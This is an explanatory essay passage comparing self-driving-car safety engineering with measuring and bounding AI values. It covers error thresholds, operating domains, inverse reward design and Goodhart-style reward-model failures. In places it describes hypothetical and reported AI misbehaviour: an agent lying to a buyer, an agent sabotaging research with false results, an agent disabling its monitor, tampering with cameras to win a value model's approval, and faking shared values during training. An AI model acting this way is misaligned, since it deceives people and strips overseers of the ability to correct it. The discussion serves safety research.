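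Waymo said that a software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district then reported five more incidents. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator found most of the known incidents happened after the update. Road safety officials therefore need to count rule violations as well as injuries. But the school bus rule has a well-known purpose, which is to protect children crossing the road, and officials can use accident data to check whether it does.

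### What could take the place of the collision

To derive thresholds for a value model, or for the behaviour of the system trained on it, a developer needs something to count. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to sell her car. The agent falsely tells a buyer that someone else has offered more, and he pays £300 more than he would have otherwise.

Complaints are easy to count and come from people outside the company, but a count of them leaves out harms that people don't notice and harms to people who have no dealings with the developer. The woman is pleased with the price, and the buyer doesn't know that the agent lied to him. The count can also include honesty as a fault, because the woman might have complained if the agent had refused to lie and sold the car for less.

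The buyer's £300 loss counts as financial injury if someone can establish what he would otherwise have paid. But the woman gained what he lost, so a developer who adds up gains and losses gets zero. If the buyer had seen through the bluff and walked away, he would have lost nothing, but the agent would still have lied. Counting only physical and financial injury leaves out dishonesty that fails, most invasions of privacy, and unfair treatment that costs nobody money.

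Regret on reflection comes closer to what people mean by acting against their values. A developer could tell both parties what happened and ask whether they wish the agent had acted differently. The buyer surely would. The woman might be ashamed, or she might say that everyone bluffs when selling a car. The developer has to decide how much each answer counts, and it isn't practical to hold such interviews about millions of transactions. People also regret following good advice when it turns out badly. A man who sold risky shares before retirement may regret it when the price doubles, even though selling was sensible.

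A lie can violate a behaviour document even if nobody lost money or found out. A developer can have models check millions of records for violations, though the judges that Zhang and colleagues used agreed only moderately on what complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The main problem is that the developer wrote the document. If the next edition allowed bluffing in negotiations, recorded violations would fall even though buyers would lose as much as before. A count of violations therefore can't show that the document itself is bad, whereas crash records can show that a traffic rule is bad.

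A developer can use all four measures, since each covers something the others miss. But combining them into one threshold requires deciding how many successful lies are as bad as one emptied bank account. Road safety has a similar problem in comparing broken legs with deaths, though people at least agree on which is worse and on what happened. With values, they may disagree about whether a bluff was a harm at all. None of the four measures is both independent of the developer's view of good conduct and broad enough to cover good conduct.

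### When one error is too many

Missing an object in one camera frame is tolerable because the next frame arrives a thirtieth of a second later, while the car can still stop. Many mistakes by AI systems are also recoverable. If an assistant books the wrong train, the user can usually change the ticket, and the developer can use the mistake to improve the system. An average error rate describes such mistakes well, but it is a poor measure of an agent that does excellent work for a year and then wipes a hospital's only copy of its patient records.

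The best-developed attempt to deal with this in a safety case for alignment comes mostly from the UK AI Security Institute. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. To make it honest, the company trains it through debates in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who is right. The argument has four steps:

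1. Training has brought the debaters close to the point where each is playing its best strategy.
2. At that point, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

Like the stopping-distance calculation, the fourth step connects an error rate to harm. Buhl and colleagues support this step by restricting what the agent can do. One copy answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

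They call such a setting "low-stakes", using a definition by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If ρ is the most that any single decision can cost and k is the delay before retraining can correct the system, then ρ · k must be small compared with everything at stake. Measure the delay in decisions, and suppose that a bad decision costs at most £100 and the company retrains the system after every 1,000 decisions. It then risks at most £100,000 before a correction. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than

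ρ · k · √T

Making a hundred times as many decisions therefore raises this limit only tenfold, and the average loss per decision shrinks. But if a single decision can cost £10 billion, the limit still allows an unacceptable loss, however soon the company retrains.

Engineers can set tolerable rates for fatal crashes, even though deaths are irreversible, because each crash harms a limited number of people and investigators can learn from it before the next. An AI system that disabled the people or the safety research meant to correct it might leave nobody able to learn from the failure. Buhl and colleagues discuss ways to extend their argument to high-stakes uses, but their main claim covers only settings where some errors are tolerable.

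They also exclude questions that involve value judgements, and expect people to have less systematic bias on the technical questions that remain. This makes the sketch more credible, but it also means that the sketch neither needs nor provides a measure of harm for values. Even for technical questions, they did not think the techniques of 2025 could support a strong argument.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly. In established practice, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find hazards and reduce the harm they could do. The paper argues that alignment researchers rarely do this enough, and have tended to argue that a finished system is safe because it shows no dangerous capabilities. The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because it starts from a specific danger, and its plans for training and using the system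 are both based on that danger.

### An argument instead of a count

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues at the University of York, 2022) proposes extending safety cases to ethics in general. Under its template, PRAISE, the developer has to argue that using a system in a particular place benefits the people affected, does them no unjustified harm, respects their autonomy, and distributes benefits and risks fairly. A fifth principle, transparency, supports the other four. Under PRAISE, the use is ethically acceptable if no one affected could reasonably object to it.

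Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary robotaxi service, which also shows how the template could reveal a problem that a crash count would miss. If the taxis halved the total number of injuries in a city but injured more wheelchair users than human drivers did, the total would look like a success, but the wheelchair users could reasonably object. In the car sale, a developer using the template would have to consider the buyer, who is harmed by the lie and gets no benefit from it.

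The template does not produce a threshold, though, and Porter and colleagues intend it to support human deliberation rather than replace it. Some people would say that a buyer can't reasonably object to a bluff, because bluffing is part of bargaining. People who disagree about this can't settle it by measurement, as engineers can settle a disagreement about stopping distance by testing the car on a track. They can only keep arguing, but the template makes them do so openly, and Porter and colleagues want those affected to take part.

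### Harms that developers can count

Much of the harm that AI agents can do is as easy to count as a collision. For example, an agent can delete files, pay the wrong person, publish passwords or order the wrong dose of a drug. People can recognise these as harms without a theory of value, and they may be most of what matters to a company deciding whether to let an agent run its payroll.

For such harms, developers can derive thresholds much as Gauerhof and colleagues did. Suppose a company's agents delete files for customers, and every deleted file stays in a recycle bin for 30 days. If an agent deletes a file that the owner wants, the owner notices in time in 19 cases out of 20. The company will tolerate one permanent loss per 10 million deletions. Since one wrong deletion in 20 becomes permanent, the permitted error rate is

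(1 / 10,000,000) / (1/20) = 2 / 1,000,000

or two wrong deletions per million. The recycle bin has the same function as the distance to the crossing, because it leaves time to correct a mistake. If records show that owners notice in only 18 cases out of 20, the company must halve the permitted rate or keep files for longer.

This argument is right about a large and growing part of what AI systems do. The threshold also avoids most of the problem of defining values, because an agent can meet it without anyone specifying what makes a file precious. The company still has to decide whether losing someone's wedding photographs is as bad as losing an old invoice, but it can ask the owners and set a stricter limit for photographs.

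To correct such thresholds using experience, people outside the company would need to know both how many losses occurred and how many files the agents deleted. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo because Waymo published its mileage. It had only a list of crashes for the other driverless fleets.

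## Limits on operating conditions

The error limits for the pedestrian detector at the crossing apply only in daylight, on a town road, at up to 60 km/h. Conditions like these make up the other half of a performance envelope. Engineers have no evidence that the detector works at night, so they must also require the car to detect when it is leaving its operating domain and respond safely.

### Writing down the boundary

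A driverless car must be able to handle every situation reasonably expected in its operating domain. According to a regulation on driver assistance published on EUR-Lex, this ability is part of the definition of an automated driving system, and it is why only such a system lets the driver disengage.

When a feature fails a test inside its operating domain, engineers can improve the feature or shrink the domain. Mobility Engineering's *Designing and Assessing Vehicle Safety Functions with a Use Case Approach*, written by two employees of a laser-scanner maker, suggests that carmakers whose emergency braking misses pedestrians in the dark could call it "Daytime" braking. Drivers already understand that "Traffic Jam Assist" works only at low speeds. The new name would be accurate, but according to the same article, 76 per cent of the pedestrians killed on American roads in 2018 died in the dark.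 Shrinking the domain makes the requirement easier to meet, but pedestrians in the dark would have to rely on some other protection.

Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain in April 2026, after an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. A better detector alone would not have helped, because the car responded badly to a danger it had already detected. On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced a temporary fix, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. With forecasts and maps, Waymo can rule out a road before any car reaches the water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Later, after problems at construction zones, the company restricted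 freeway driving until it could find the causes, as NHTSA (2026) records in another recall.

### Noticing the exit

Twelve of the 19 practitioners whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed brought up operating domains. Some limits on these domains are easy to monitor. A program can compare the clock with the time of sunset, or the car's position with a map. Other limits depend on perception, so engineers have to specify what the car should detect, how, and how accurately. If the limit is "no heavy rain", they need a measure of rain and a tolerable error in that measure. A car that underestimates the rain may keep driving without evidence that it is safe, and one that overestimates it may stop unnecessarily. Rain may also obscure the cameras that the car uses to measure it.

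Out-of-distribution monitors, such as SMIRK's anomaly detector, look for unfamiliar inputs and so don't need a list of conditions. Czarnecki and Salay describe one design, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. After training on ordinary street scenes, the network rebuilds similar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. If x is the image and x̂ the rebuilt version, the monitor raises an alarm when

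‖x − x̂‖² > τ

The left side measures the difference between the two images, and engineers choose the threshold τ. A low threshold rejects more strange inputs but also more inputs that the system should accept, such as the images of SMIRK's construction worker.

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in critical systems. Five had trouble deciding what a monitor should measure. Models output a confidence score, but it was unclear how that score related to whether the model was right. One safety manager asked, "But what can actually go wrong here?" Four could see only a model's inputs and outputs, in one case because the supplier kept the details secret, so they couldn't work out how a fault inside the model would spread.

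Monitors also use computing power that cars can't spare, and can delay urgent decisions. One interviewee said that passing detections through a second check reduces the number of correct detections. Another objected that engineers were moving responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when it should rest on both. The ten interviews show that adding a monitor creates another component whose requirements are hard to write, but they can't show how often monitors fail.

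### Slowing down and stopping

When a car reaches the limit of its operating domain, it should hand control to a person who is ready to take over, or perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre". This manoeuvre aims to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE, the engineering body whose definitions carmakers use, defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Engineers can also have the car respond earlier. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that detect an approaching limit and restrict what the car does before driving normally becomes unsafe. For example, a car could slow down as fog thickens and stop only if the fog keeps getting worse.

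Stopping can be dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line while another vehicle follows it. Under their assumptions, the researchers judged this fallback unsafe.

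Regulators may not hear about such stops. According to UN News (2026), a draft United Nations regulation would require automated cars to drive at least as well as a competent human. SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out in a comment that the draft's reporting rules did not require a report when a car reached its fallback condition but stopped in an unsafe place. According to the United Nations notice (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

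Brettin and colleagues propose a different way to draw the boundary. Suppose a remote operator is steering a driverless car through a construction site outside its domain. If the connection fails, the operator can't control the car, and the car's own software isn't designed for that site. They would therefore let the car enter only where it could still reach a minimal risk condition without the operator, using a system built for that purpose. This avoids having to guarantee a perfect radio connection, which they consider almost impossible.

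### A reward function as evidence

The closest formal counterpart for values is *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). A designer writes a reward function with certain environments in mind, and the function may be wrong in others. The conference abstract gives the example of a reward written for clean roads that makes a car drive too fast on snow. *Inverse Reward Design* proposes that a robot should treat the reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the environments the designer had in mind.

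Their main example is a robot that has to reach a target quickly and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so the reward function doesn't penalise it. To work out what she might have wanted, the robot assumes that she probably chose a function that leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

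Here w is a possible set of true values, with one number for each kind of terrain, and P(w) is the robot's prior probability for it. The designer wrote the values w̃ for the environment M̃. φ̃ is the average amount of each terrain the robot would cross there if it followed w̃, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were true. β is the designer's assumed skill. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. Dividing by it prevents a set of values from getting a high probability just because it rates all behaviour highly.

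M̃ contains no lava, so the amount of lava in φ̃ is zero whichever reward function she writes. The value of lava is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), and drops out. The robot learns that she prefers dirt to grass, but its beliefs about lava do not change.

Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each square of dirt subtracts 1. The direct route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and the detour crosses eight of dirt. The robot considers two possibilities, that lava is harmless (0 points) and that it is deadly (−100 points).

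| Route | If lava is harmless | If lava is deadly |
|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 17 | −83 |
| Around it | 12 | 12 |

A robot that takes the reward function literally gives lava 0 points and drives through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. Uncertainty alone doesn't protect the robot, because one that maximised its average score would still cross the lava if it assigned lava a less than 5 per cent chance of being deadly.

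In small simulated worlds, this method avoided lava much better than following the reward function literally did. It worked even when the robot had no category for lava and received only a list of 50 measurements for each square. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to put lava into one of those categories, and if it picked "target", the robot had a reason to enter the lava.

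The researchers acknowledge other limits. A cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The true values must also be among the possibilities the robot considers, which is easy to arrange for four kinds of terrain. Finally, judging the worst case requires a point of comparison, and whoever picks it is in effect choosing the safe state. If the robot compares every route with staying where it is, it stays put whenever it is very unsure. Comparing routes with typical behaviour in the designer's environment worked best in the experiments, probably because the test maps were similar to the original ones.

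Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using such uncertainty well would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer compare possible reward functions and updates the robot's beliefs after each answer. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with a planner that avoids actions whose reward is uncertain.

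Developers of language models can't apply the formula directly, because nobody has a list of the environments that thousands of raters had in mind. But the idea still applies to a single request. If a user asks an assistant to free up disk space while picturing a disk full of old downloads, her request is good evidence that she wants the downloads deleted, but almost no evidence about what she wants done with her wedding photographs.

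### When to ask

The assistant could ask her about the photographs. A simple rule is that it should ask when

p · h > c

where p is the probability that its best guess is wrong, h is the harm if it acts on a wrong guess, and c is the cost of interrupting her. If there is a 2 per cent chance that she wants to keep a folder whose loss would be as bad for her as losing £500, the expected harm is £10, and a question is clearly worth the trouble.

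The rule depends on a good estimate of p. An assistant will never ask if it is confidently wrong, and if it doubts everything, it will ask about every file until the user starts clicking "yes" without reading. Developers can test for both errors by giving a model pairs of requests that differ in one detail, such as whether the user has a backup, and checking whether it asks only when the detail is missing. This is practical for common tasks because users can say afterwards whether the question was useful.

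When many machines request human confirmation at once, the requests can pile up and cause delays. This happened to Waymo's robotaxis in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the Saturday of the outage, but that a backlog of requests left some cars waiting so long that they added to the congestion. The company eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

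Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and raised the possibility that hundreds of stuck robotaxis could block roads during an earthquake or fire. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if each car's software and remote helpers treat that car as independent of the others.

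Waymo's cars were requesting help with a situation they could already handle. Each request may have been sensible, but the company had planned for smaller outages. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and an operator takes a minute to answer each one. About 17 operators can keep up. If a power cut makes every car send ten requests an hour, the company needs about 167. Waymo has since given its cars more information about outages so that they send fewer requests, which helps only if the cars make good enough decisions without an operator.

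The people who answer also need to be competent. Senator Edward Markey (2026) found that robotaxi companies' standards and qualifications for remote helpers vary widely, and asked NHTSA to investigate. Companies whose AI agents pass difficult cases to employees face the same problems. If a bank redesigns its website overnight, thousands of agents may get stuck the next morning, and the staff who step in may know little about the affected customers.

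### Limits on tasks, tools and users

Developers can also reduce the number of unfamiliar situations that a model meets. They can restrict its tasks and tools, and they can release it in stages, first to a few users and then to more as they learn how it behaves. Most of these measures have a counterpart in driving:

| Driving | AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Approved roads and weather | Permitted tasks and tools |
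| Monitor for unfamiliar images | Classifier for unfamiliar or risky requests |
| Lower speed | Permission to read files but not change them |
| Remote operator | Question to the user or handover to an employee |
| Opening in one city at a time | Staged release |
| Pulling over | Stopping and reporting what remains to be done |

Limits on tools are the easiest to set because an ordinary program can enforce them. An agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. Staged release is less of a restriction on operating conditions, but it limits how many people an unexpected failure can harm. Like any small test, it can miss rare problems.

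### An assistant without a boundary

A general assistant has no operating limit equivalent to the town road. In one afternoon it might help someone with a tax return, a eulogy and a quarrel with a neighbour. People pay for it partly because they don't have to check whether their problem is on a list. A developer can exclude subjects, such as the design of weapons, but that still leaves almost everything people talk about.

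A monitor for unfamiliar inputs can miss a request that raises new questions of values, because the text itself may be ordinary. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to suggest a rent for a two-room flat and write a polite letter to the tenant. The training data contain many such letters. But if most landlords in the city use the same assistant, its suggestions may push up rents across the city, much as if the landlords had agreed on a price. The monitor can't detect this from any single request. It might also flag a request in Faroese for a puffin recipe, although this raises no new question of values for the person asking.

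Stopping is also a less reliable fallback for an agent than for a driverless car. Suppose an agent is switching a family to a new health insurer. It cancels the old policy, then stops to ask about a question on the new application that it can't answer. If the parents are on a plane, the family is uninsured while the agent waits. Stopping can be dangerous for driverless cars too. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about cars that had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. But a car's engineers can list the main places where stopping is dangerous, such as level crossings and tunnels, whereas for an agent the danger depends on the task and how much of it is already done.

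The proposal by Brettin and colleagues carries over well. The agent should take a step only if it could stop safely afterwards, so it should buy the new insurance policy before it cancels the old one. A developer can require this order without defining the family's interests. For unfamiliar tasks, the agent has to work out which stopping points are safe, which requires some of the judgement the fallback was supposed to replace.

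An agent can also change the conditions in which it works. A car doesn't cause the rain that takes it out of its domain, though a fleet of stalled robotaxis can cause a traffic jam that none of them was designed for. An agent that can write software and open accounts can give itself abilities that nobody considered when setting its limits. It may even disable the monitor, as one of OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Developers therefore need to put the monitor and the permissions where the agent can't alter them, a precaution that engineers rarely have to consider for a pedestrian detector.

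### Narrow deployments

Many AI systems have a narrow purpose, and their boundaries are as easy to write as those of "Traffic Jam Assist". A pharmacy might use an agent only to renew existing prescriptions. The agent could be allowed to look up a prescription, order the same drug and dose, and pass the customer to a pharmacist. A program can check every order against the prescription and refuse any that differ, so the agent can't order the wrong tablets even if it completely misunderstands the customer. The agent can stop fairly safely as long as a pharmacist is available and the customer hasn't run out of tablets.

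This reply works for many commercial uses. The boundary applies to actions that a program can recognise, so it doesn't have to describe values, and the developer can widen it one action at a time. As with the flooded roads, the company can also keep the system away from conditions it handles badly without first teaching it to recognise them.

The boundary is incomplete if the agent can talk freely. A customer renewing her blood pressure tablets might mention that they make her dizzy and ask whether she could take half. The program that checks orders doesn't control the agent's answer. The pharmacy can restrict the agent to fixed replies, or instruct it to refer all medical questions to the pharmacist and accept that it will sometimes fail to recognise one. If the pharmacist has gone home, the customer may ask a general assistant instead, whose developer can't exclude such questions as easily.

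## Recognising a concept and optimising for it

The pharmacy restricts its agent to a short list of actions because it doesn't trust the agent's judgement about anything else. Some researchers think that such distrust may turn out to be excessive. Learning algorithms have picked up other concepts that nobody can define, so they may also pick up human values. The argument has four steps:

1. Models can learn an undefinable concept accurately from examples.
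2. Human values are a concept of this kind.
3. The remaining errors are too small to do serious harm.
4. Developers can get a system that has learned people's values to act on them.

Pedestrian detectors are good evidence for the first step. Most of the dispute is about the last two.

### Faces without noses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that human value is fragile. If someone wrote down everything people value but forgot boredom, the best future by that list might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Someone drawing from memory, such as a child, might forget the nose, but software trained on photographs almost never does. Grace looked at a website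 of computer-generated faces and found hardly any with odd features, though she once saw a face made of neon green goo. Forgetting boredom is likewise a mistake people make when they write values down, so it is weak evidence about systems that learn values from data.

Grace adds that people's values differ, probably even after long reflection, so "human values" cover a range. An AI system whose values fell within that range might do no worse than a person whose values differ somewhat from one's own. She also says she can't describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic.

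One version of this claim has a simple proof. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s, and U′(s) the value that a model assigns to it. Suppose that

|U(s) − U′(s)| ≤ ε for every outcome s

A system that picks the best outcome according to U′ then loses at most 2ε. In the worst case, it overrates the outcome it picks by ε and underrates the truly best one by ε. If the model is never wrong by more than 1 point on a 100-point scale, the loss is at most 2 points, however many outcomes the system searches.

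Grace's critics accept the proof but doubt that the condition holds for every outcome. They expect learned values to be nearly right in familiar cases and badly wrong in a few others. Suppose people train a value model by judging outcomes through security cameras. An AI system that tampers with the cameras can then get an excellent score while thieves empty the building. The model's average error may be tiny, because nobody tampered with a camera in the training data. Generated faces are judged by how they look, so a comparable failure can't be hidden. Grace mentions that the error could also be large if a system pretended to share people's values during training. She thinks the error is plausibly very small if developers can avoid that.

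### Asking a language model what is good

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett made a related argument based on language models, in response to a line of thought that goes back to Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In the essay, a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building has a device that grants wishes literally. He wishes for her to be further from the centre of the building, and the device gets her out in a way that kills her. He didn't specify that he wanted her alive and unhurt, and there is no obvious end to the list of things he left out.

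Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could already tell a good rescue from a bad one. It answered ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He concluded that developers would soon have a function that they could query about any outcome and that would tell good from bad about as reliably as people do. He argued that MIRI's researchers had expected such a function to be hard to build and so should become somewhat more optimistic, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the answers.

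GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its successors are much more capable, so the recognition part of Barnett's argument has become easier to defend.

### Knowing values and acting on them

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares reply that they never thought understanding was the obstacle. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky explains that the complexity of human values matters for what a superintelligent system has to want, not for what it can understand. A con man, for example, may understand his victims' values better than their friends do.

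MIRI's defenders also argue that good aims should be harder to instil than accurate beliefs. A system with false beliefs about chemistry will fail at chemistry, and the flawed reasoning that produced them will probably cause errors in other subjects, whereas a system with the wrong aims can still be an excellent chemist. Learning to reason well therefore corrects beliefs in many subjects at once but does not correct aims.

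Training can correct a system's conduct. If half the training examples reward good conduct, training penalises bad conduct as much as mistakes in chemistry. But the same good conduct can come from different motives, so it doesn't show that training has corrected the system's aims. The motives a system ends up with depend on how training generalises, and the evidence from Anthropic's experiments with ethical reasoning is encouraging but incomplete.

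Barnett's argument also suggests that developers who have a model that can judge outcomes could get around the problem by connecting another system directly to its judgements. One critic objected that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Someone else replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could read the whole plan and comment on every step.

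Yudkowsky's objection is about the connection between the judge and the system it judges. Any judge has to exist physically somewhere. If the judge is a person who presses a button, a system that wants the button pressed may drug the person or build a robot to press it. Barnett expects supervisors to stay in control, because checking work is usually easier than doing it and developers can use other AI tools to help. The dispute has moved from whether the judge knows right from wrong to whether its verdicts stay reliable when another system is searching for ways to get its approval.

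Soares grants that a language model can give good advice about getting a woman in labour to hospital when the car has a flat tyre. He says the hard part is finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for".

### The most face-like image

Soares made the same point about faces when he replied to Grace, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". The faces on Grace's website were made using two networks, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from photographs. After training, people normally use only the generator. If they instead searched for the image that scores highest with the discriminator, or with a face detector, they would probably find something that no person would call a face.

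Some of Grace's defenders answer that nobody uses these systems that way. A generator turns random numbers into an image, and setting those numbers to their most probable values produces a normal face. Diffusion models, which have largely replaced the older design, also produce samples that resemble their training images, and improve with more computing power. A planning system could work similarly by generating plans that resemble sensible ones and favouring those with good results.

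Soares's side answers that a typical example is often not what people want. Someone who asks for an excellent essay doesn't want the most probable essay, which, taken literally, might be a single word. For faces there is little conflict, because a good picture of a face is also a typical one. But a plan to cure a disease that nobody has cured can't closely resemble the plans people have tried. Diffusion models that make plans have a setting for how strongly to favour the goal, and one of Grace's defenders acknowledges that turning it up produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. Staying close to familiar examples therefore gives protection but somewhat limits what the system can achieve.

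Another counter-reply is that an agent need not try to maximise the activation of its own concepts. A man who wants a happy marriage doesn't search for whatever would most strongly trigger his idea of one. He would have no reason to take a drug that convinced him his marriage was wonderful, because he cares about the marriage itself. An AI system that had learned to care about people in this way wouldn't look for situations that fool its own judgement.

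This may well be right about some agents, but it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which favours high-scoring answers whether or not the model has high scores as a goal. But training can reinforce only the answers the language model produces, so a flaw in the reward model does no harm if none of those answers exploit it.

### The best of a hundred

The simplest way to optimise for a score, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains, is best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) To see what this does to errors, suppose that the score, or proxy, of each answer is

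U = V + X

where V is the answer's true value and X is the error. Let V and X be independent, each with a normal distribution, an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For an answer picked at random, the expected error is 0.

Suppose the program now picks the answer with the highest proxy score out of 100. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. U has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages about 2.5 × √2, or 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they contribute equally to the winning score, and about 1.8 of the 3.5 is error. The value model is as accurate as before, but the program has picked an answer that the model probably overrates.

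The winner's true value is also about 1.8, compared with 0 for a random answer and 2.5 for the answer a perfect judge would choose. So optimising for an imperfect proxy can be well worth doing, even though the result's true value is only half its score.

This moderate outcome depends on large errors being extremely rare. Under a normal distribution, an error above 10 has a probability of about 1 in 10²³. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large errors are uncommon but not nearly so uncommon. Suppose, for example, that the error exceeds x with probability

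1 / (x + 2)² for every x above −1

The average error is still 0, but an error above 10 now has a probability of 1 in 144. The two kinds of error have very different effects on selection (the figures are approximate):

| Answers compared | Normal error: score | Normal error: true value | Heavy-tailed error: score | Heavy-tailed error: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 16 | 0.3 |
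| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 175 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers is hardly better than a random one. It scored highest because of one enormous error, and its true value made almost no difference. Choosing among 10,000 answers gives an even worse result than choosing among 100.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. They also consider the usual safeguard, which is to penalise the trained model for moving too far from the original one. Developers measure the distance by the KL divergence,

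D = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / p₀(x))

where p(x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer x, and p₀(x) is the probability that the original model did. Picking the better of two answers gives a D of about 0.19. Suppose instead that the original model would give a certain nonsensical answer once in a billion times, and that the reward model mistakenly gives this answer a score of 10,000. A trained model that uses it 1 per cent of the time raises its average score by about 100, but D is only about 0.15. The penalty barely registers the change, because the model behaves normally in the other 99 per cent of cases. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach any average score in this way while D stays as small as one likes and its answers get no better.

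Real reward models may not have such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two small open ones, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would have pushed D above 13, while raising the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but they warn that future reward models may have heavier-tailed errors.

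### When errors and value are not independent

The calculation for normal errors also assumes that the error is independent of the true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post from which the paper grew, drew criticism for this assumption. An expert usually judges a research proposal well. But if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the expert's opinion may be unrelated to its quality, and this error doesn't behave like random noise.

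Making a judge more accurate can lower the value of the answer it selects. If true value is again normally distributed, and the judge's errors are independent of it with a standard deviation of 2, the winner's expected value keeps rising as selection gets stricter. But if the judge stops making errors about answers whose true value is more than 1 above or below the average, and judges the rest as badly as before, the winner's expected value stays below 1 however strict the selection. This is because an excellent answer now gets exactly the score it deserves, while a mediocre one occasionally gets a much higher score by luck. The original judge also overrated some of the excellent answers, so those could still win.

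In the titles of the paper and the blog post, "catastrophic" means only that selection achieves nothing. The selected answer is worse than a random one only if achieving a high score reduces its value. This happens if, say, an assistant with limited time spends it making a report look thorough instead of checking the figures.

### Cases that somebody chose

A pedestrian detector's output mostly has no effect on which cases it encounters, since people don't dress to exploit its errors. Its average error on a fair sample of streets is therefore a reasonable guide to its error on the next street. When developers use a value model as a training target, or an agent uses one to compare plans, the model is applied to cases that a search has selected for their high scores. Its average error on a fair sample may be a poor guide to its error on those cases.

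Even in a self-driving car, a planner that compares 100 possible paths and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk will be slightly biased towards paths where the detector has missed someone. But all the paths run through the same street, which limits the bias, and an obstacle sensor can check the chosen path.

The trouble becomes serious for perception when somebody does choose the images. An adversarial image is one that a person or program has altered in order to fool a classifier, often so slightly that people can't see the difference. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a program changes each of them by 0.01. If it picks the directions at random, the changes nearly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03. If it raises every pixel with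 a positive weight and lowers every other one, the score rises by

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10

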